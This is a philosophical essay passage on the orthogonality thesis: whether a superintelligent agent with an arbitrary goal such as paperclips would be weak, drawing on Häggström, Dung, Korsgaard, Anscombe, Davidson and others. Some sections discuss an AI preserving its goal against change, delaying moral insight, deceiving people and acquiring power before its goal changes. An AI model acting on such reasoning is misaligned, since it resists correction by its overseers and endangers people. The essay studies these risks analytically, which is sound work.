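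Müller and Cannon say that the program cannot have certain thoughts, such as that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström replies that for an agent that wants only to win at Go, negative utility means fewer wins. If killing all humans leaves the number of wins unchanged, killing them has zero utility, so the claim is false and the program rejects it because it reasons well.

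This reply is a little too convenient. People who say that it would be bad to kill everyone are not talking about Go, and a program that understood them would know that. Häggström therefore also considers fixed meanings of "bad" that do not depend on the program's goal. Killing everyone might be bad because it breaks the Ten Commandments, or because it lowers the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The program could agree that killing everyone would do both and still do it, since it cares about neither. This second reply is better than the first, and it leaves only the possibility that "bad" refers to an objective fact that motivates anyone who understands it.

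Müller and Cannon anticipated four possible defences of the orthogonality thesis. An intelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them, or it might revise them but not act on the new goals. Müller and Cannon thought all four conflict with what we know about people.

Häggström rejects the first option because a superintelligent agent can, by definition, think in any way humans can. He rejects the last because an agent's goal, as AI researchers use the word, is whatever its actions aim at. If a paperclip-making agent announced that it now valued ecosystems but kept making paperclips, its goal would still be paperclips. He leaves open how often a superintelligent agent would reflect on its final goals. People reflect on their lives more than other animals do, so a more intelligent agent might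 reflect more than people do, but this could depend on how engineers design it.

The agent might also reflect on its goal and keep it, and Häggström thinks it usually would. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It has not yet changed its goal, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips they would produce. By that standard, preserving ecosystems looks like a bad idea.

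The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems really are more valuable than paperclips and switch goals. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips only until something worthier turned up. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that agents can have fixed final goals. The same reasoning also implies, implausibly, that nobody has ever changed a final goal. A nun who loses her faith and leaves the convent, for example, would never have had serving God as a final goal.

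The human examples still need an explanation. Häggström suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, so our flexibility need not be a sign of intelligence. He compares the single-minded machine to a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This comparison is awkward for him because many addicts hate their craving and try hard to lose it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests instead that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise by thinking about them. But some people have overridden even these drives by starving themselves to death for a political cause.

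Müller and Cannon make a good case that a capable agent could examine its own goal. They do not show why it would reject that goal unless it already cares about something else or reason itself supplies a standard for judging goals. They also accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. So their argument does not support the idea that an agent that never questions its goal must be weak.

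### If there are moral truths to find

Moral realists can say where the missing standard comes from. If it is true that paperclips are not worth pursuing for their own sake, a sufficiently intelligent agent might discover this as it discovers other truths. Häggström sets out three conditions that would have to hold for the discovery to make the agent good: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that has learned them will act on them. He calls these conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and concedes that if they all hold, most of his replies to Müller and Cannon fail.

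Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers' views on parts of the package. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. The Tall Order also requires that moral motivation always outweighs other motives, which people who hold both views need not believe.

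Some realists argue that an intelligent agent would learn moral truths just as it would learn mathematical ones. An agent that planned to turn the Earth into paperclips would have to know calculus, and it would also know that no bachelor is married. It could not learn such things just by looking, so it must be able to find truths by reasoning, and these realists see no reason why its reasoning should fail when it comes to value. They think an agent that reasoned superbly about everything except ethics would be as strange as one that reasoned superbly about everything except black holes. They also point to human history. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which people have since used to question many of their inherited instincts.

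The comparison between mathematics and ethics overlooks how mistakes in each affect an agent's success. A paperclip maker that miscalculates will order too little wire or build a factory that collapses, so it has a strong incentive to calculate correctly. Being wrong about whether paperclips are worth making doesn't reduce the number it makes, so the same incentive doesn't apply to ethics. The agent might still become good at ethics, because skill at reasoning can carry over from one subject to another, but we can't infer this from its success.

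Critics of the realist argument also doubt that reasoning always leads to moral truth. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of beliefs. But if several sets of moral beliefs are consistent, the one an agent reaches may depend on the beliefs it starts with, and a paperclip maker starts with beliefs very different from ours. The realists reply that reasoning can do more than make existing beliefs consistent. Someone who has never thought about Parfit's Tuesday man may simply come to see, on reflection, that the man's attitude is absurd.

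A capable agent might give up an arbitrary goal, but Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is a poor example of intelligence having that effect. Parfit gave him no false beliefs to correct, so all he could still learn is that he has a reason to care about future Tuesdays. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence alone would teach him that.

As historical evidence, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is the most striking exception, and most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria soon left. In a summary of his article, Dung allows that their intellectual ability seems to have helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of those who left, including Albert Einstein, were Jewish, and they didn't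 need unusual moral insight to oppose a government that was persecuting them.

An agent that gave up making paperclips because it found the moral truth might still be dangerous to us. Häggström cites a possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the one true morality might be to produce as much pleasure as possible. An agent that discovered this and acted on it would have a strong reason to turn all available matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to meet that standard, so the agent would have reason to convert them too.

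### Understanding what suffering is like

Some people also argue that anyone who is not profoundly disturbed by torture has not understood it. On this view, a machine that tortured people to make more paperclips would not know what agony feels like. If it found out, it would see that agony matters more than paperclips and would stop, so a machine that knew everything could not be cruel.

Yudkowsky's paperclip planner shows how a machine might lack this understanding and still be very good at dealing with people. It needs to predict what they will do when they are in pain or afraid of it, including what they will say, how much they will pay and when they will fight back. It might model a human brain in enough detail to predict all of this, and even that philosophers will write papers on how no description captures what pain is like. But it can use the model without sharing the feelings, just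 as a vet can know that a plastic bag will terrify a horse without being afraid of the bag.

Someone might object that accurate prediction is not full understanding, because the planner still does not know how pain feels. This may be true, but knowing how a state feels is different from being moved by it. If full understanding required sharing the motive, nobody could fully understand a conscious paperclip maker without feeling a powerful urge to make paperclips. Few of us would regard our lack of that urge as a gap in our knowledge. The objector can reply that agony really is bad, whereas paperclips are not really good. That reply depends on moral realism, and on the further claim that whoever grasps the badness will act on it.

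If the planner simulated a person in pain precisely enough, the simulation might itself be conscious and in pain. This would not by itself change what the planner does, because the planner uses the simulation only to predict what people will do. The simulated person's wish for the pain to stop would change the planner's behavior only if it affected how the planner chooses between plans.

People use their own feelings as a quick guide to other people's, so a planner without feelings might need more data and computing power to make the same predictions about people. But this disadvantage would come from how the planner models people, and a planner without feelings would have it even if its goal were to provide hospital beds.

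### Why an unmoved agent may be no less able

According to internalism, a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation to be good. So if there are moral truths and a superintelligent agent could state them all, it seems guaranteed to have some of that motivation. Dung thinks this misunderstands internalism, which he takes to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what happens in a mind after it makes one.

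His example is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory but does not care about it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers and gives good advice. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they say she is not sincerely judging something to be wrong when she calls it wrong. She may be using the word in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong, or she may not have fully grasped the concept. Internalism would then be like a club's rule that only people who have paid their subscription count as members. Every member has paid, but the rule doesn't make anyone pay.

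If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. Internalism does not imply that such a machine is impossible. "This is not comforting", Dung writes. Without making sincere moral judgements, the machine could still predict what decent people will do, write a persuasive essay on why killing is wrong and find the quickest way to kill everyone.

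A moral realist could argue that such a machine is not superintelligent because it does not know that killing is wrong, and a superintelligent agent would surpass us in moral knowledge too. We can accept this definition. The machine would then fall slightly short of superintelligence, but it would still be just as good at getting iron. Kantians who think that every agent is committed to moral ends could similarly refuse to call the machine an agent, though they would need a different argument.

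Dung grants his opponents the strongest form of internalism to make his task harder. Many internalists hold weaker views. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Many also think that other desires can outweigh moral motivation. Both qualifications make it easier for a machine to know what it ought to do and still do something else.

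Dung adds that a successful objection would need to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving skills unless it has certain final goals. This would be a claim about how minds acquire skills. Railton has suggested that moral learning and other kinds of learning may depend on each other in roughly this way, but internalism gives no reason to think they do.

### Would an agent protect its goal?

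Häggström and Dung both answer the claim that a capable agent would drop its goal with the familiar reply that changing a goal usually makes the original goal less likely to be achieved. Dung gives the example of someone who wants his football team to win. If his loyalties changed, he might join the opposing team, which would make his old team less likely to win. So while he still wants his team to win, he has a reason to stay loyal.

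*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets out the conditions this reply needs. The agent must care only about maximising its utility function and be intelligent enough to foresee that some action would alter that function. Such an agent will never choose that action, even if it can rewrite its goal. Gallow studied Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent whose intrinsic desires are unknown to us, and found that decision theory gives such an agent some bias towards preserving its desires.

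An agent can sometimes serve its goal best by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a paperclip maker is captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the paperclip maker's code. The captor orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. Even if the paperclip maker thinks there is only a one in a million chance that the captor will keep this promise, obeying gives it an expected hundred billion paperclips, against almost none if it refuses, so it obeys. On some newer theories of rational choice, however, it should refuse, partly because others have less reason to threaten an agent that never gives in to threats.

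*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses such cases to separate two forms of the thesis. The strong form is that more or less any goal can be combined with more or less any level of intelligence in any environment. The weak form is that each such combination is possible in some environment. In the captor's world, any intelligent agent would soon give up the paperclip goal, but it would do so because of a threat. If the captor had wanted staples, a machine that preserved ecosystems would have had to give in too.

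In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to the familiar reply. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Writers who expect agents to protect their goals appeal only to means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons its goal breaks no rule of means-rationality, because it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

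In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Her decision may have been odd, but it is hard to say when she failed to do what her goal required, since nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

The incoherent shopper helps show why this is plausible. Many philosophers think he could become coherent either by intending to get on his bike or by giving up the shopping. If coherence allows him to give up his end when he learns what it requires, it is not obvious why it should forbid Ronya to give up hers on a Monday night.

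The obvious objection is that Ronya could see on Monday what would happen on Tuesday. One critic makes this objection in an online discussion of the paper, using another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press the button. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is neglecting something necessary for getting one.

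Southan, Ward and Semler discuss this kind of objection. They agree that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of a means it will later need. If Marian threw away her paint, she would wake up wanting to finish the wall but be unable to. They make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because if Marian gave up her goal, she would wake up not caring about the wall and so would never fail at anything she was trying to do.

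The critic's argument seems stronger. On the first day, Marian wants the wall to be blue, not merely to avoid failing at whatever she is trying to do. Losing the goal would keep the wall from being blue just as losing the paint would, and she knows this when she chooses. Means-rationality requires taking the necessary means, and someone can neglect a necessary means without ever experiencing failure.

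But the paper's claim is weaker than its title suggests. In the same discussion, Southan agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so it is usually rational to keep it. He denied only that abandoning a goal is irrational. He also said that the paper doesn't predict what an AI will do. Agents might have other reasons to keep their goals, and many human goals, such as a pacifist's refusal to kill, seem to involve caring about the future in a way that rules out giving them up casually. He does not think every final goal has to be like this, because he counts any end that an agent intends for its own sake as a final goal, and an agent might intend such an end without minding whether it still has that goal tomorrow.

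### How an agent scores its own future

Much of the disagreement is about how an agent with a goal values a future in which it no longer has that goal. Southan's critics in the discussion wrote this out in formulas. An agent can judge every future state by the goal it has now, and so maximise the expected value of

Σ V₀(s_t)

where s_t is the state of the world at time t, and V₀ measures how good that state is according to the agent's present goal. Or it can judge each state by the goal it will have when that state arrives, and maximise the expected value of

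Σ V_t(s_t)

Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can make 100 a day and has two days. Overnight it can rewrite its goal, so that on the second day it wants cakes instead and bakes 500 of them. The machine gets one point for each paperclip or cake that it wants.

| How the machine scores the two days | Keeps its goal | Switches to cakes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both days by today's goal | 200 | 100 | Keep |
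| Each day by that day's goal | 200 | 600 | Switch |
| Today only | 100 | 100 | Either |

The machine that judges every day by today's goal will protect that goal, as Bostrom expected. The one that judges each day by that day's goal will switch to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, perhaps wanting the sun to rise. The machine that cares only about today has no reason to protect or change its goal. So whether an agent preserves its goal depends on how it values the future, and being good at finding means isn't enough to ensure that it will.

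This weakens the usual reply to Müller and Cannon. But nothing in Southan, Ward and Semler's argument makes goals change for the better, so it gives little support to the view that capable agents would give up bad goals in particular. The numbers would be the same if the machine had started out providing hospital beds. If no rule of means-rationality forbids an agent to drop its goal, an agent with an admirable goal is also free to drop it, and could end up wanting paperclips.

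It is therefore unclear how long an arbitrary goal would last. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's goal as a point that can move around a space of possible goals until it settles. The point can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but it always settles on the goal that the true morality prescribes if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of places to settle, with the agent's starting goal determining which one it reaches, or the point might never settle. To predict whether a particular machine would keep a paperclip goal, an engineer would have to find out how it revises its goals and what other agents would threaten or offer it.

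### Power before insight

Even if every capable agent would eventually give up an arbitrary goal, the goal need not weaken it in the meantime. In the table, all three machines make exactly 100 paperclips on the first day, even though one is about to stop caring about paperclips and another never will.

A critic who infers that an agent is weak because its goal is bad therefore has to show that the agent would become wise enough to reject the goal before it became clever enough to deceive people or take control of resources. None of these arguments establishes that order. People who are foolish about what matters in life can be very good at running companies and armies, and an agent might find it much easier to outwit a bank than to settle a question in metaethics.

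An agent that judges the future by its present goal might also try to delay the insight. If it predicted that a long study of moral philosophy would end its interest in paperclips, it would have a reason not to start, or to assign the study to a separate program that could not change the agent's goals. This would take foresight and self-control, so the agent might keep its goal because it plans well.

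An agent that gives up its goal does not automatically lose the power it gained while pursuing it. A machine that stops trying to make paperclips will still have the factories, money and influence it acquired. People who had hoped that its strange goal would keep it weak would then face a powerful agent with a new goal, which might be better or worse than the old one.

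## The case that nothing with wholly arbitrary goals is an agent

Asking how long an agent would keep an arbitrary goal assumes that something could have one. Some philosophers doubt this, either because they think pursuing an end involves seeing it as worth pursuing, or because they think a creature has ends only if most of what it does makes sense to us. On either view, a machine that seemed to have wholly arbitrary goals, such as Agent A, would produce results without planning them, as a river reaches the sea.

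### What it takes to neglect the means

Most philosophers accept that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asked what gives even this requirement its authority. She argued that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends.

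Korsgaard's argument depends on the idea that people must be able to break a requirement of reason. In *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she discusses telling someone that she ought to see a dentist about a tooth. Some people think this means only that she would want to go if she understood what the visit would do for her. Korsgaard replies that this turns advice into a prediction. It allows for a person who gets the facts wrong, like someone who makes a martini with white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka, but not for a person who knows the facts and still fails to do what her end requires.

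Suppose the woman with the bad tooth fully understands that she needs to see a dentist but stays at home watching television. If her ends are just whatever moves her most at the time, her end this afternoon is to watch television, and she has taken excellent means to it. For her to have neglected the means to her end, as we want to say she has, she must have committed herself to the visit in a way that survives her not feeling like it. For Korsgaard, this means that she regards the visit as something she has reason to make. Korsgaard also thinks that nobody can regard something as a reason without accepting a general principle about reasons, and that this commitment leads eventually to Kant's moral law. So if a thing's ends answered to no standard, the rule about taking the means to one's ends would not apply to it, and it could not break that rule by bungling.

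Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, replied that people are often very skilful in pursuing ends they do not endorse. Many of us, for example, are good at putting off difficult work, and he calls this kind of skill cleverness. In another example, a teacher goes to the beach when she should be teaching, without accepting that the pleasures of the beach are a reason to skip class. Wallace agrees with Korsgaard that it must be possible to fail to carry out a choice, but he sees no reason why the choice must include a judgement that the action is worthwhile. A plan seems to be enough. If the teacher decides to catch the ten o'clock bus and dithers until it has gone, she has failed by the standard of her own plan, whatever she thinks of the trip. A machine that planned to make a thousand paperclips by Friday but never ordered the wire would fail in the same way.

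Even if Wallace is wrong, Korsgaard's conclusion is about what reason can require, not about what a machine will do. She draws this distinction herself when she rejects the view that principles of reason merely describe how our judgements affect our wills. A machine may therefore still take the means to its goals even if the requirement to take them does not apply to it. If engineers built a machine that always took the best available means, it could never break the requirement, so on her view the requirement would not guide it, even though the machine would always act without delay.

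### Whether every end leads back to humanity

Julia Markovits argues that every agent is committed to valuing humanity. If her argument worked, a paperclip maker would be incoherent. Worsnip reconstructs from it an argument that all immoral people are incoherent. In this reconstruction, every immoral action frustrates the end of respecting humanity. An immoral person who has that end is incoherent because she defeats her own purposes, and one who lacks it is incoherent for lacking it.

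Worsnip points out that if the first kind of person sincerely but wrongly believes she is treating someone with respect, she frustrates her own end without any clash among her attitudes. But his main objection concerns the second kind, and he thinks it applies to Korsgaard's theory as well as to Markovits's. The person who flosses without caring about healthy teeth may have two attitudes that go badly together, but bad combinations are not always incoherent. Proposing marriage to your partner tonight might be a good idea, and so might watching a gory horror film together, yet doing both could be a terrible idea. Someone who intends to do both because she thinks it would be wonderful is wrong about that, but her intentions don't contradict each other.

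The flosser would be incoherent if she valued flossing as a means to healthy teeth but did not value healthy teeth. Worsnip accepts this kind of requirement, but it only commits people to valuing the ends for which they value other things. A machine that values wire for the sake of paperclips must value paperclips, but it need not value anything further. Markovits could derive the value of humanity from a looser notion of coherence, one that includes judgements about which ends are good enough to stop at. Worsnip replies that this would defeat her purpose. She wanted coherence to be an "Archimedean point" that people who disagree about reasons could all accept, and they will not all accept a notion that already includes one side's answer.

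### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe uses an example about wanting in *Intention* (1957) to make her argument. She imagines you telling someone, "I want a saucer of mud." They will probably ask what for. If you say that you don't want it for anything, they may try to help by suggesting that the mud is a symbol of something, that it is delightful, or that you would just like to have something to call your own. If you reject every suggestion and say that philosophers have shown that people can want anything, and that you happen to want this, Anscombe thinks you are talking nonsense.

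She thinks that someone who wants a thing must be able to say what seems good about it, but the answer may be mistaken or wicked. Even Milton's Satan, who takes evil as his good, passes this test, because he can say that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. Wallace's angry people may pass too, since Wallace thinks people see at least some value in anything they choose. The test therefore excludes very few human goals.

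It does seem to exclude the goal of Yudkowsky's paperclip planner, which needs no view about what makes paperclips good. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man in a similar state, who turns on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. Quinn argued that this disposition gives the man no reason to turn on radios, and we may hesitate to call it a desire. Still, he does turn them on, and if he is resourceful, hiding the batteries won't do much to stop him.

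Anscombe also wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. A dog that scratches at the door shows this sign, although it cannot tell us what is good about going out. Adult humans who try hard to get something can usually also say what they see in it, so they show both marks of wanting. A paperclip maker would try very hard to get paperclips but have nothing to say in their favour. Its power depends on how well it tries to get them, even if Anscombe's defenders can fairly deny that it wants them in the full human sense.

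### Two readings of one machine

Donald Davidson and David Lewis approached goals by asking how someone could work out what another creature believes and wants. We cannot observe beliefs and desires directly, and the same behaviour fits many combinations of them.

Suppose a machine has to choose which of two factories to run. Factory 1 makes paperclips on 90 per cent of days and hospital beds on the rest. Factory 2 makes paperclips on 20 per cent of days and hospital beds on the rest. The machine always runs factory 1. We might conclude that it knows what the factories make and wants paperclips. But we might also conclude that it wants hospital beds and has the two products the wrong way round, so that it believes factory 1 makes beds on 90 per cent of days and factory 2 makes them on only 20 per cent. If getting what it wants on a given day is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the two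 readings give the same expected utilities:

| Reading of the machine | Factory 1 | Factory 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips and is right about the factories | 0.9 | 0.2 | Factory 1 |
| Wants hospital beds and confuses the two products | 0.9 | 0.2 | Factory 1 |

Davidson thought we choose between such readings by assuming the creature is broadly reasonable. In *Mental Events* (1970), he wrote that we look for a theory on which a person is consistent, believes truths and is "a lover of the good", all by our own lights. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis stated a similar principle, that we should credit a person with the beliefs and desires he ought to have, given the life he has led. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis used Anscombe's example of a desire for a saucer of mud, and said we would be wrong to ascribe such an unreasonable desire when a more reasonable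 reading fitted the behaviour equally well.

Both philosophers considered this more than a useful method. They held that the best interpretation of a creature determines what it believes and wants. On their view, if no interpretation makes a creature broadly reasonable, it has no beliefs or desires, and therefore no plans.

But being reasonable about the world can conflict with being reasonable about ends, as in the table. To interpret the machine as pursuing good ends, we have to suppose that it is badly confused about factories it inspects every day. When it finds a hospital bed on the production line and melts it down for wire, we have to invent another mistake. After a hundred such days, the kinder interpretation no longer fits the behaviour equally well, so Lewis's principle no longer favours it. An interpreter who assumes that the machine is mostly right about the world will soon discover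 that it wants paperclips, and can then predict what it will do next.

### One odd goal and a mind that is odd throughout

Davidson argued that we can recognise a mistake only against a background of things the person gets right. Most people with an odd goal get plenty of other things right. Talia, who intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, presumably also wants lunch and dislikes toothache. Parfit's Tuesday man cares about most of his pains in the ordinary way. Nothing in Davidson or Lewis suggests that these people are not agents.

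A paperclip maker looks like a harder case because it has no other final goal to balance the strange one. Yet almost everything it pursues from day to day would be familiar from an ordinary manufacturer, such as cheaper iron, a reliable electricity supply, honest suppliers and fewer inspections. An interpreter could start with these instrumental goals, which make sense in light of one another, and work back to the single end they serve.

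We can also imagine a creature with thousands of unrelated final goals. It wants a saucer of mud on Monday, then seven twigs, then nothing that starts with the letter B, and it never returns to any of them. Countless interpretations would fit its past behaviour, and none would help us predict what it would do next. Davidson and Lewis have a good case that this creature has no goals to discover. But a creature whose behaviour shows no pattern would not steer the world in any direction either, so it is not what people fear when they imagine a powerful machine with an absurd aim. Both creatures have wholly arbitrary goals, but the argument from interpretation works only against the one with no pattern.

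### Practices instead of final goals

*After Orthogonality*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, argues that rational people do not have final goals. Instead, they act from practices, such as mathematics, friendship or athletics. A practice is a network of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that sustains and develops itself, because doing it well today tends to lead to more of it being done well later. The essay quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and helps generate further good mathematics. On this account, a good mathematician cares what her proofs lead to, but does not treat them merely as means to producing as much mathematics as possible. She promotes mathematics by doing it, which blurs the line between her final and instrumental goals.

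The essay proposes a decision rule for an agent that values a quality such as kindness in this way. An action earns utility for how kind it is, up to a limit, and further utility for how much kindness it will probably bring to the agent's later actions, up to a lower limit. Suppose the limits are 10 and 3:

| Action | Kindness now | Later kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very kind act with little later effect | 8 | 1 | 9 |
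| A slightly less kind act that teaches the agent a lot | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| A cruel act that leads to centuries of kindness | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent chooses the second action. It never chooses the third while a kind alternative is available, no matter how many centuries of kindness the cruelty would bring. An agent that wanted only to maximize total future kindness might well choose the third.

This is an attractive picture of how people care about mathematics or their friends, but the essay does not show that a paperclip maker is impossible. It concedes that agents that simply optimise for outcomes "may well be a natural type of agent". A footnote adds that we can still describe agents with practices as maximising expected utility, though their utility functions would look unnatural. The essay is mainly meant to persuade developers to build a different kind of agent.

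The essay does argue that optimisers have a weakness. The parts an optimiser builds up to achieve its goal may distort that goal or take it over. The essay compares this to a government that sets up secret police to protect democracy and pays them more whenever they report finding an enemy of democracy. But an optimiser with a sensible goal, such as more hospital beds, would have the same weakness.

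Practices can also be terrible. A band that raids well will win plunder and recruits, which make the next raid easier. The essay admits that some forms of "anti-excellence" can promote themselves. It also does not settle where a practice ends. A mathematician who picks up a pen or takes a bus to her office is arguably doing mathematics or something close to it, and the essay leaves open whether an AI that harvested the Earth for computing power would be doing mathematics too. An agent without final goals could therefore still be very dangerous.

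### Calling it something else

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch criticised constitutivism, the attempt by Korsgaard and others to derive the requirements of reason and morality from what it takes to be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without the aim that agency supposedly requires. When told that it isn't an agent, it replies that we may classify it as we like and that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". Enoch compared agency to chess. The rules of chess determine how you may move a knight if you are playing, but they can't give you a reason to play. He argued that the standards of agency would likewise bind us only if we had some further reason to be agents.

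Enoch asked why anyone should be an agent, but his reply also works against someone who expects a machine to be weak because it isn't an agent. Suppose Korsgaard or Anscombe is right, so that the paperclip maker has no ends and wants nothing. We can call it a shmagent that shmwants paperclips and still ask whether it will get hold of our iron. The wire, the factories and the machine's computers are the same whichever words we use. Internalism had the same limitation, because it implied only that an unmoved machine was not making sincere moral judgements.

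Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that we can stop playing chess to consider whether to play, but we cannot stop being agents to consider whether to be agents, because only agents can consider that question. Even a person deciding whether to end her life is weighing reasons as she decides. So a shmagent that really argued with us would be an agent. Ferrero grants that some beings could be truly indifferent to the standards of agency, but they could not take part in the argument. If one of them made the sounds of Enoch's speech, it would be like a parrot taught to recite it.

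This may be a good defence of constitutivism, but it gives no reason to worry less about the machine. A philosopher can ignore a parrot that recites Enoch's speech, but a machine that enters the right passwords can get into a bank's accounts whether or not it is an agent.

### Whether anything could plan without being an agent

Ferrero also asks why we should expect shmagents to resemble agents at all, as Enoch assumed when he described the two as very similar. The change of name does not answer this question. Ferrero thinks a being indifferent to the standards of agency could resemble an agent for long only in extraordinary circumstances. He illustrates this with a joke in which a man explains the telegraph as a very long dog that wags its tail in Springfield when someone pats its head in Boston, then says that a radio works the same way but without the dog.

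Someone who describes a machine that deceives, bargains and plans like an agent but lacks agency may be offering the same kind of explanation. Renaming something that plans flexibly across many subjects doesn't show that it could exist without the structure that Korsgaard or Anscombe describes.

There are still reasons to expect a similarity. Anything that reliably obtains iron has to deal with the same miners, prices and locks, whether or not it sees a point in having iron. If engineers keep the designs that succeed and scrap the rest, that selection will explain the resemblance. Chess programs already find excellent moves, and hardly anyone thinks they see winning as worthwhile. But chess is a single, well-defined task, while a machine that runs a business must also handle problems that nobody has defined for it and people who ask it to explain itself.

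Perhaps it can do this only if it is an agent in Ferrero's broad sense, which means that it can act on its appreciation of reasons, ask for reasons and give them. A paperclip maker could plausibly meet that standard. It could treat a supplier's low price as a reason to buy, ask why a delivery was late, and explain its decision to a rival supplier. It would then be an agent with an arbitrary final goal. Enoch's *Shmagency Revisited* (2010) examines how far his challenge depends on the details of particular constitutivist theories. Those details matter here because a constitutivist can exclude the paperclip maker by adding a further condition, such as valuing humanity or seeing something desirable in paperclips. But she then has to show that a machine that failed this condition would also plan badly.

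Ferrero does not try to derive particular requirements from agency, and he mentions critics who think agency does not provide enough to support them. Yudkowsky's planner would not meet the extra condition, but it exists only on paper. Engineers could test whether the condition matters by giving the same design different goals. If it handled unfamiliar problems well when its goal was hospital beds and badly when its goal was paperclips, that would support Korsgaard and Anscombe better than any analysis of the word "agent".

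## When a strange goal makes its holder weaker

Giving the same planner different goals could also show whether some goals weaken their holders. For example, a goal might lead the planner to make bad trades or scare away people it needs to deal with. The planner would then be weak because of its goal, even if it chose its means skilfully. This would support the inference about agent A and its goal G only if the goals that weaken their holders are also the irrational ones.

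### Three men who ignore Tuesdays

How much Parfit's Tuesday man loses through his irrational attitude depends on the details of his case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) discusses two versions of the man that the philosopher Sharon Street distinguished, and adds another.

In the version closest to Parfit's own description, the man starts to care about a Tuesday's pain at midnight, when that Tuesday begins. Street pointed out that this man effectively works against himself. On Monday he plans to make sure that he will suffer on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plan, almost as if a new agent had taken over his body.

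Street's other man, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pains every day of the week, including Tuesdays. Perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history, he goes through regular periods of detachment from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. Street thought Indy was not so obviously irrational. Chappell replies that Indy isn't really responding to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. He prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is quite sensible.

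Chappell's own version is a man whose psychology never changes and who discounts pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. To separate him from Indy, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience and gives each of them two options. One is intense suffering on Tuesday, while brainwashed into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach from the pain. The other is moderate suffering on Wednesday. Chappell's man chooses the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he doesn't, he no longer seems reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to Tuesdays is as irrational as ever.

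### What a change of mind costs

The man who changes at midnight can lose a lot of money. Suppose he is due a mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday a clinic offers to replace it with agony on Tuesday for £1, and he accepts because he cares about pain on Wednesday but not on Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he does care about that day's pain, so he pays the clinic £50 to switch back. He then has the mild pain he would have had anyway, and he is £51 poorer. If the clinic did this every week, he would lose £2,652 a year.

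A man with any skill at prediction would realise on Monday that he was going to buy his way out on Tuesday, so accepting the offer would leave him with the same mild pain on Wednesday and cost him £51. He would refuse, but he would still have a pain that he would happily have paid £1 to avoid. To get what he wants on Monday, he has to stop himself from changing the booking on Tuesday, perhaps by paying the clinic extra to make it final or by leaving his money with a friend until Wednesday.

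| Version of the man | Monday | Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
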